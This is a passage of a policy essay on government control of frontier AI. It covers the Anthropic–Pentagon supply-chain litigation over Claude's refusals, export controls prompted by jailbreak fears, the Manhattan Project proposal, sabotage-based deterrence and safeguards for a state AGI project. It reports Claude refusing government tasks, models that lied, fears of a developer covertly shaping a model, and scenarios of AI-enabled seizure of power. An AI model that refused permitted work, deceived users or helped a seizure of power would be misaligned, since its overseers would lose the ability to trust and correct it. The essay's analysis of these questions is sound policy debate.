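| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
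| Which court decided | District court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result for Anthropic | Set aside on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

Both laws require the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law applies to a contractor's private business. An aircraft maker, for instance, could keep using Claude to design airliners but not for Pentagon work.

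The label still worried customers who had nothing to do with the military. More than a hundred corporate customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of doing business with the company. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 law can go only to the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the court nonetheless thought Anthropic would likely suffer some irreparable harm in the meantime.

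### Why the courts disagreed

In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The only risk analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote three days after Hegseth had announced the outcome. In it, he wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin pointed out that the two prohibitions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. Talk of a risk began only after the disagreement became public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

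The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before use. The government offered no contrary evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

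Lin concluded that openly arguing about contract terms is nothing like covert sabotage. She also found that officials had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand, and she found no evidence in the record that they had considered milder measures. Under her ruling, the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude.

A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. In their reading, a company can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to follow principles the company wrote and to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had more than once refused tasks for government users. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does,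 not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch didn't help its case. In April the appeals judges had asked whether the company could affect its models "before or after" delivery, as the law firm Jones Walker noted, and the majority based its answer on Anthropic's influence before delivery. The Pentagon will need new versions of any model it uses, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The majority also thought Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic entirely instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company campaigned for AI regulation. It held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by hearing Anthropic's objections after the exclusion.

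Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (AP, 2026). She argued that "manipulate" in the law should refer to deceitful acts, as neighboring words such as "sabotage" do. In her view, Anthropic had enforced its restrictions honestly and openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

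The different statutes explain much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law, which requires an adversary. But the statutes' different definitions of risk can't explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin's account fits the February announcements better, because a customer who only wants a different supplier has no reason to forbid other companies to deal with the old one. The majority could leave that boycott aside because it was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. The courts also weighed Claude's refusals differently. Lin examined one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and gave it little weight, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

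Critics of the appeals ruling object mainly to its breadth. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words indicate which threats it had in mind. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), says contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a risk. If shaping a product's behavior counts as manipulation regardless of motive, the definition could cover every AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests.

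On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

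### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Officials had objected in the spring that Anthropic restricted the military's use of Claude too much, but in June they worried that its safeguards against other users were too weak. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department feared users could jailbreak the company's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to bypass their safeguards and use them for malicious purposes.

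On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is-informed letter", which lets the department require one company to get a license for a particular product without writing a rule for the whole industry. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before it exported Mythos or Fable or let any foreign person use them. This applied even to foreigners on Anthropic's staff, because export law can treat giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

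Anthropic took both models away from all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reported. Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, after 18 days, writing in a letter that a license was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

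Lutnick attributed the change to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic had worked with the department on a security review, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, and had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

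### Whether a supplier should have a veto

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can stop funding a program, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, is more moderate. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects when a vendor the military has come to rely on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

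Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the prohibitions. A commander under attack might not have time for the call. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at the May hearing that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. A supplier that refuses two uses today might refuse more next year, after the military has built its systems around the product.

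Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular military operations. Its limits covered two kinds of use, and the Pentagon had known about them for years. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a government that doesn't trust a model can choose not to buy it. That is a good answer while several labs sell models of similar quality, and Hegseth said he had other vendors. But if one company had a decisive AI lead, the state would have to accept that company's terms or do without the best AI. The company's usage policy would then have some of the force of law, even though no legislature had passed it.

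People who welcome the veto see it as a check on the state. A government that wants to watch its whole population, or use force against it, has always needed thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some of them refuse, resign or talk to reporters. If AI does their work, the company that supplies it may be the only party outside the government with a chance to object beforehand. Amodei made a related argument in a January essay, calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. Restricting the government to "lawful" uses offers limited protection, because the government's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and a court may never hear about a secret program.

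Anthropic's contract was a weak check, however. The company could not have detected a violation. Its refusal also did not leave the military without AI, because OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off. In a memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". A supplier's refusal stops a government only if every other capable supplier also refuses or none exists. The executives of a sole supplier could also use their veto for purposes other than protecting civil liberties.

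Limits trained into the model would be harder to evade than a clause in a contract. They would also alarm a military more, since the model could refuse a request during an operation. The D.C. Circuit has now accepted that such training can count as a security risk. Legislation would avoid some of this conflict. If Congress banned AI-enabled mass surveillance of Americans, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude it, and nobody would need to rely on Anthropic's judgment. A company's refusal would then matter mainly when the government was prepared to break the law.

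### How much independence Anthropic had

Anthropic publicly refused its government's demand, kept both prohibitions and stayed in business, completing its record share sale nine months later. It could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer because most of its revenue came from elsewhere. It also helped that a court blocked the broadest measures within a month. A smaller lab with one large government contract would have found it much harder to refuse.

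The quality of its models also gave Anthropic some leverage, because the administration evidently wanted to use its best model even though it wanted to punish the company. In April, while the government was calling Anthropic a security risk in court, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defense. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started to use it.

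The export controls limited that independence more tightly, and the government did not need to own any shares in Anthropic to impose them. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, but it could not keep selling its strongest models to anyone else once the Commerce Department objected. It complied, and was able to sell the models again by satisfying the department. Even a successful lawsuit might have taken longer than the 18 days the restrictions lasted, and a few weeks could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion.

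If a company held a decisive AI lead, the government would depend on it more and also fear it more. A frightened government might try to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened to do. He never carried out that threat, so the courts did not have to decide whether the act can force a lab to drop its restrictions or retrain a model. Even if the government compelled a lab to sell, the Pentagon's last stated worry would remain, that a developer might quietly build its own judgments into the next version. Every lab could do that, including the ones that agreed to Hegseth's terms. A government that took the worry seriously would have to supervise the training closely or build the model itself.

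## A US government project on the model of the Manhattan Project

Under the most ambitious plan for state control, the US government would direct a single national effort to build AGI and then superintelligence, much as it built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project. Companies might still own the chips and employ the researchers, but the president and his officials would decide what to train and how to use it.

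Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he presents it mainly as a forecast rather than a recommendation, and expects the government to have one under way by 2027 or 2028. He compares the politics to the US response to Covid. In February 2020 hardly anyone in power took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. He thinks a frightening demonstration of AI, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, could change minds in Washington just as fast.

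He thinks nationalization is possible, with the state taking ownership or direct control of AI companies or their most advanced work, but he expects a looser arrangement. The labs, the cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and the labs would merge more or less voluntarily. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity. Most civilian uses would come later, as the Boeing 707 airliner came after the company's bombers.

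### Superintelligence as a weapon

Aschenbrenner starts from the premise that superintelligence would decide wars. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another essay in the series, he points to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the US-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. But the coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked better at night and in dust storms, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

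Aschenbrenner treats this as an example of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a country two or three years ahead would have a lead of about that size. He thinks even a nuclear-armed rival would be helpless, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip in and disable its missiles.

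The Gulf War is good evidence that a large army with old equipment can lose badly. It is weaker evidence of how quickly a country can gain such an advantage, since the coalition countries had spent decades building and training with their weapons. A superintelligence that designed a new drone would still need a factory to make it. Aschenbrenner answers that hacking alone might shut down a rival's forces before any new weapon went into production. The premise also requires the rival to stay far enough behind. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* considers it unlikely that either the United States or China will gain such a lead and keep it.

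Even if superintelligence would decide wars, the state might not have to build it. AI could turn out to be less like a bomb than like electricity, which thousands of firms use to make different products. Armies protect the secrets of their own vehicles without running the car industry, and they could perhaps protect military AI in the same way. A reader of *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, defended Aschenbrenner's view by arguing that the hard part is making the chips and assembling an enormous cluster of them to train the model. A thief could skip that work by copying the finished weights, the reader argued, so the government has to guard the weights and probably the researchers too. This defense makes the case for a state project depend almost entirely on security.

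### Keeping the weights from China

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could catch up by building more than the United States and stealing American algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometer chips, which were behind the best but good enough for AI. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. American labs' better algorithms might in a few years be worth as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but only if Chinese spies failed to copy them. The spies might also steal the weights of an AI that could do research by itself. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and finish first by taking less care.

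He doubts that any private company could withstand an intelligence service whose top priority was stealing the company's model weights. A state project could vet its researchers, monitor them constantly, have them work in rooms built for classified material and limit their freedom to leave. It could also physically protect its data centers. He thinks security alone makes the project necessary.

RAND's judgment that labs would need help from security agencies to resist the most capable states partly supports the argument that a government project would be more secure, but the original Manhattan Project is evidence against it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the bomb the Soviets tested in 1949 closely followed that design.

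A national project would also have to buy the same hardware as everyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that components from existing supply chains could put Chinese backdoors deep inside the project's data centers. Factories in Taiwan fabricate and package most AI chips, and moving that work to the United States would take years. Private labs have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer them, but the government couldn't make the model weights safe simply by taking charge of them.

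Aschenbrenner's estimate of China's industrial strength has held up less well than his worry about theft, since Chinese labs are still short of computing power in late 2026. They have kept up partly through distillation, which a company can stop by keeping its best models in-house, without the need for a government project.

### A chain of command borrowed from nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the US government without the help of staff, because AI would have replaced most of them. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the nuclear arsenal. He also says the special governance structures at AI labs collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to OpenAI's board in 2023. The American military could already seize power, but courts, Congress, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have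 restrained it for centuries. He would rather rely on these institutions than on a company's bylaws, and he notes that nobody gives private companies nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for avoiding one-man rule, however. As Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit that authority for a first strike, most Americans polled are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons finds the comparison with AI useful because it shows the danger of giving one individual so much responsibility. That danger applies to the heads of AI labs as well as to presidents. Moving a decisive AI lead from a company to the White House on the nuclear model would transfer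 control from one person to another, although the second would be elected.

Gibbons also finds that nuclear weapons and AI do harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon kills when someone launches it, while an AI model does harm after a company releases it for general use and some users turn it to malicious ends. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of that release. A chain of command like the one for launching them might therefore work for the military's own use of AI but help little in deciding which models the public should get. Gibbons argues that people who use the analogy have also paid too little attention to how nuclear safety compares with AI safety and to the Manhattan Project framing itself. Gibbons adds that the government needs time to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

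Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship creates a bigger difficulty for his argument. He warns that a ruler with superintelligence could have a perfectly obedient robotic army and police force, and would no longer need to fear coups or popular revolts. He has China in mind, but an American president could have the same robots. The officers Aschenbrenner relies on to refuse illegal orders would then matter much less. He suggests requiring Senate confirmation for the project's key officials, partly because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about the Manhattan Project. That would help keep unsuitable people out, but it would give the Senate little control over what officials do once they are confirmed.

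### What Washington has adopted

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding. The proposal was therefore closer to a very large procurement program than to the Manhattan Project, which the army ran.

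Two months later, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, sent the president a memo about winning the competition with China. In *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, it recommends several "moonshot" programs in parallel, arguing that AGI isn't purely a matter of hardware and that the country can afford more than one attempt. One would be a large computing cluster near Washington, on a military base, where permits come faster. A general would lead it, as in Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program. A steering committee modeled on the one that promoted radar and the atomic bomb in 1940 would organize the effort for six months. The memo leaves open whether to nationalize anything and recommends only that the government clarify its role and that of private companies.

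Both proposals assume that China is racing too. As evidence, the memo names two Beijing institutes that openly aim at AGI and says the US has no such program. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the same day as the commission's report, calls the report's evidence "threadbare". A 2025 analysis by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cited in *Against racing to AGI*, found that neither public statements nor known investments showed that China was racing to AGI. Two research institutes don't amount to a national crash program, but the lack of public evidence isn't conclusive, since a secret program would leave few public traces.

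The Trump administration has adopted the goal of beating China and much of the language of a Manhattan Project. Energy secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, as Gibbons recalls, and the national AI plan of that July had "Winning the Race" in its title. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research with federal laboratories, not to take over the development of AGI.

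On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name overstates what he announced. The group's members include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and it will report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It will coordinate federal policy and consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Trump hasn't said what powers it will have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Days earlier, he and six companies signed a voluntary agreement for the companies to police their own technology. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", which is close to Aschenbrenner's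 view, but Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with the industry.

The government has not set up the Project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essays' forecasts in May and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but most of the political ones were not. The labs hadn't merged, Congress hadn't voted trillions for a project, and the government hadn't used the Defense Production Act to start one. Export controls had loosened, although November's rule on computing power abroad has since tightened them. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 hasn't passed, but for now the government wants the lead to be American and leaves companies to build and direct the AI.

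### How often the government has controlled new technology

Past innovations give a rough idea of how unusual a government takeover would be. The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important ones, such as the computer and the first synthetic virus. It covers technologies that came to be used across the economy, ambitious goals that a scientific field set out to reach, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. An exploratory study of 27.5 cases from 1886 to 2023 found that the US government had controlled about 7.7 of them, or 28 percent. Control meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The numbers aren't whole because some projects had shared control.

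| Innovations | Cases | Under US government control |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 19% |
| Costing the equivalent of $1 billion or more today | 8 | 38% |
| Costing less | 19.5 | 24% |

AGI is expensive and relations with China are tense, so the higher rates seem more relevant. The study gives an illustrative figure of 30 or 31 percent after adjusting for either cost or international tension. Contractors completed only about a fifth of the government-controlled innovations and government employees completed the rest, so a joint venture in which labs built the AI would be unusual even among state projects.

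A critic objected to how the study coded some cases. The study codes the airplane as having no government control because the Wright brothers were private inventors, although Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government in the Second World War. It codes the decoding of the human genome the same way, although the government initiated, largely funded and directed that work. The critic added that if the original inventor determines the code, AI is already a private technology, because the scientists who devised neural networks had little to do with the government. The study defends its codes as reasonable on average and adds that nobody knows which stage of AGI development will be crucial.

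Recoding both disputed cases as full government control would raise the overall rate only from 28 to about 35 percent. The small sample is a more serious weakness. The rate for expensive projects comes from three cases out of eight, and recoding one of them would move it by more than 12 percentage points. The study also can't account for the money already in AI. The Manhattan Project cost nearly $2 billion, about 0.3 percent of the country's output over three years, at a time when no company would have paid for a bomb. Anthropic's commitments for computing power alone are many times that cost, even after adjusting for inflation, so the labs don't need government funding, though the government may still want control of AI.

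### Racing and the time it leaves for safety

Aschenbrenner wants a lead over China partly for safety. Developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or switch much of their computing power to safety research. He argues that a two-year lead would give them time to do this, but that with a two-month lead they would rush ahead. He expects that competition would prevent private labs from slowing down, and that the situation would change too quickly for ordinary regulation. He also thinks a treaty is unrealistic, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He isn't confident that a government project would handle the dangers well, but he thinks startups would do worse.

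*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, replies that racing undermines the safety research it is supposed to make time for. Testing a model for dangerous behavior does little good unless the developer can stop when the results are bad. And if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

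Supporters of racing answer that researchers need stronger models to study and to help with their work, so slowing down would gain them little. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, but they point out that technical research can't remove every danger. Preventing a war over AGI, or keeping it away from people who would misuse it, also requires laws and agreements, and better AI can speed up legislation and negotiation only to a limited extent.

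They describe the choice as a game between two countries. The first column of numbers represents the view of people who favor racing, and the second takes the objections into account. The numbers mean little beyond how they rank the outcomes.

| What the countries do | Value if racing is as good as its supporters think | Value after the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
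| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

With the first set of numbers, a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2, although both could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a lower value to a two-sided race, because it is dangerous, and to winning alone, because the winner may not get a decisive lead. With these lower values, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, so mutual restraint can last.

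Even with the revised numbers, racing is better against a rival that is certain to race, since it is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, because they don't think any country is certain to race no matter what others do. The best choice therefore depends on whether one country's decision influences the other's. Suppose that China will certainly race if the United States does, and that if the United States holds back, China does too with probability *p*. Restraint is then worth 3*p* on average. Racing is worth 2 with the first set of numbers and 1 with the revised set, so restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds in the first case or one third in the second. But if China would behave the same either way, the United States never does worse by racing with either set.

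Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an American crash program would strongly influence China, because it could persuade China that it needed one too. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort anyway once its leaders see what AI can do. Nobody knows how Chinese leaders would react, but if they did make an all-out effort, a publicly announced American project would surely be one of the reasons. The US government could learn something about China's response by trying restraint first, but a project that had already set China racing would be hard to call off.

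### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

China might also respond to an American project by trying to sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because they expect rivals to respond this way if one country tries to build the means to dominate them. They would instead use the threat of sabotage to deter any country from trying, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

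Under MAIM, each major power watches the others' largest AI projects. If one seems to be heading for a decisive lead, its rivals start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that fails, they move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers. Because every government can foresee this, none makes a bid for superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe such threats would cost far less than a race and be less likely to fail.

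Schmidt's think tank had recommended Manhattan-style programs only two months before he co-wrote this paper. Its memo overlaps with the paper in one respect, because it also asked for options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AI systems that rivals had turned into weapons against the United States. A US government that prepared such attacks while running its own project should not be surprised if China did the same.

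Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, and an attack is usually easy to recognize. MAIM requires governments to act before a rival has done anything to them, based on a guess about how close its AI is to a threshold nobody has seen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe that crossing this threshold would bring either a catastrophe or a decisive lead. A government that doesn't believe this may go ahead with its AI project and be shocked when it is attacked.

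Better defenses could make MAIM more dangerous. A state project would have tighter security than today's labs and might have huge numbers of AIs fixing flaws in its software. If spies and hackers could no longer get in, China could threaten the project only with missiles. It might then fire on a data center because of a mistaken report about what was being trained there. Aschenbrenner wants to defend the project's data centers against sabotage and attack, but defenses that stopped sabotage would leave China more reliant on force.

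Deterrence would probably also be temporary. As chips and algorithms improve, a developer will eventually be able to surpass today's most advanced systems without a giant data center that rivals can find and hit. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject MAIM, because a race could lead to nuclear war too and a delay would leave more time for safety work and diplomacy. They can't say whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of escalation, and they put more hope in international agreements that countries could verify and enforce. A trillion-dollar cluster would be very hard to hide, so a Manhattan Project for AI would have to be ready for sabotage from the day China finds out about it.

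### How a state project might run

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts to examine how to make such a project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should start one.

The government could begin by taking control of computing power. Under the Defense Production Act, it can require companies to accept contracts for national defense and direct the distribution of essential supplies. If it reserved enough chips and data centers for its own project, no company could train a frontier model outside it. The labs would stay privately owned but could no longer compete, which would come close to nationalization. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but people dispute whether it would be feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

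Inside the project, technical staff would probably be the first to notice a danger, so she wants strict rules about when they must report to the leadership:

- at fixed intervals, for instance every quarter;
- whenever effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, has grown by a set factor (in their own safety frameworks, OpenAI used a factor of two, Anthropic four and Google DeepMind six);
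- whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous capabilities.

For emergencies, she proposes a channel modeled on CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having a representative argue their case, and somebody would have to resolve the complaint rather than just file it.

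Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not be responsible for reducing that risk, so they would have less reason to play it down. Developers would have to make a positive case for safety before moving to the next stage. Either staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with binding powers granted by Congress, would decide whether to train a new model or give existing AI systems wider permissions. It would also limit how much of the research AI could do by itself.

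Another division would follow foreign AI programs and prepare for crises, including the theft of model weights, a rival's development of AGI, a threat of military action and an attempt by insiders to seize power. A further team would work on ways to check compliance with an international agreement, such as controls built into chips. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to be free to abandon the race if it can't find a way to control the AI. It should also decide early how it would use a decisive lead without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She admits that such a use may be impossible, in which case the project should turn to diplomacy.

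The plan would improve on what any lab has now, at least on paper, but the project's purpose would undermine it. Officials who had obtained trillions of dollars to beat China would find it very hard to tell Congress that they had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board binding powers for this reason, and the board might well stop an overconfident project director.

A president who wanted to abuse the AI would be much harder to stop. The act of Congress that created the board could protect its members from dismissal, but in 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law that allowed dismissal only for cause. A president could also claim that national security required him to overrule the board, and few people would know because the project would be secret. The board could then halt a training run only if the people operating the computers obeyed it instead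 of him.

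## One Western project or several

A Manhattan Project for AI would put the government in charge and reduce the number of American frontier projects to one. Neither change requires the other. The government could give orders to several labs at once, and one company could absorb its rivals without becoming a state project. The question of how many projects there should be is therefore partly separate from the question of who should run them.

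Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025) for Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. They expect that centralizing AGI development, either by merging all the existing projects or by shutting down all but the leading one, would take substantial government involvement. By "Western" they mostly mean American, because they assume that AGI will come too soon for a serious developer to emerge outside the United States and China. They count Google DeepMind as American because most of its data centers are in the United States.

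### Racing at home and with China

A merger would end racing between American labs. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is real but possibly small. Teams inside a single project can still race each other, and regulation can restrain separate labs without merging them. Competition can also produce something like Amodei's race to the top, because labs look for faults in each other's models and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

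Some readers doubted that customers would reward safety. In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter said they had seen no race to the top on safety. After OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they added that people, including the commenter, complained about models that blatantly lied but kept using them because they were so capable. Davidson accepted the point but changed his mind only a little, because he didn't expect an ordinary government project to do much better. Regulation has also been slow. Two years after the analysis appeared, the leading labs had a voluntary agreement with Trump, and Amodei was still asking for a law to bind them all.

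The effect of centralizing on the race with China is harder to predict. A country that is far ahead can slow down without losing its lead, so a larger American lead should mean less racing. Pooling all the labs' chips would probably speed up American development now, which might let the United States race less later. But China might respond by centralizing too, and might be better at it. It might also try to hold the Americans back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. And pausing would be politically harder for a project set up to beat China, even with a bigger lead. Hadshar and Davidson don't think anyone can be confident about the net effect, but they guess that the race would intensify.

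A merged project might not even be faster. Xavier O'Rourke, replying to *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix a failing training run. A badly run organization with ten times the budget could achieve less than a good one, and a sole project would probably be worse run than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that merging might slow progress, but said she could change her mind if it gave the project much more computing power.

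John Wentworth, another participant in the debate, thought centralization would probably slow progress massively. People who fear losing control of AI might welcome that. Davidson called welcoming a slowdown reasonable, but he didn't want one caused by bureaucracy, which also makes a project less competent. He thinks competent people will have to set priorities well while AI is becoming dangerous.

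The debaters' main historical evidence was nuclear fusion. In the 1960s many groups were trying different reactor designs and learning quickly. Then one faction won most of the public money for ever larger tokamaks, which confine hot gas with magnets in a ring-shaped chamber, and progress became very slow. Others replied that fusion had to wait for better magnets and electronics, so pooling money may have been a response to the difficulty of the problem, not the cause of slow progress. AI labs already have methods that work, which suggests that merging them would leave fewer ideas undiscovered than consolidation did in fusion, though more would be lost if superintelligence needs a different approach.

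### Protecting one set of weights or several

A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money for security than any one lab, and closer help from government agencies. Hadshar and Davidson accept that its weights would be harder to steal. But they expect China to try harder and sooner to steal them, which would leave the project less time to build its defenses.

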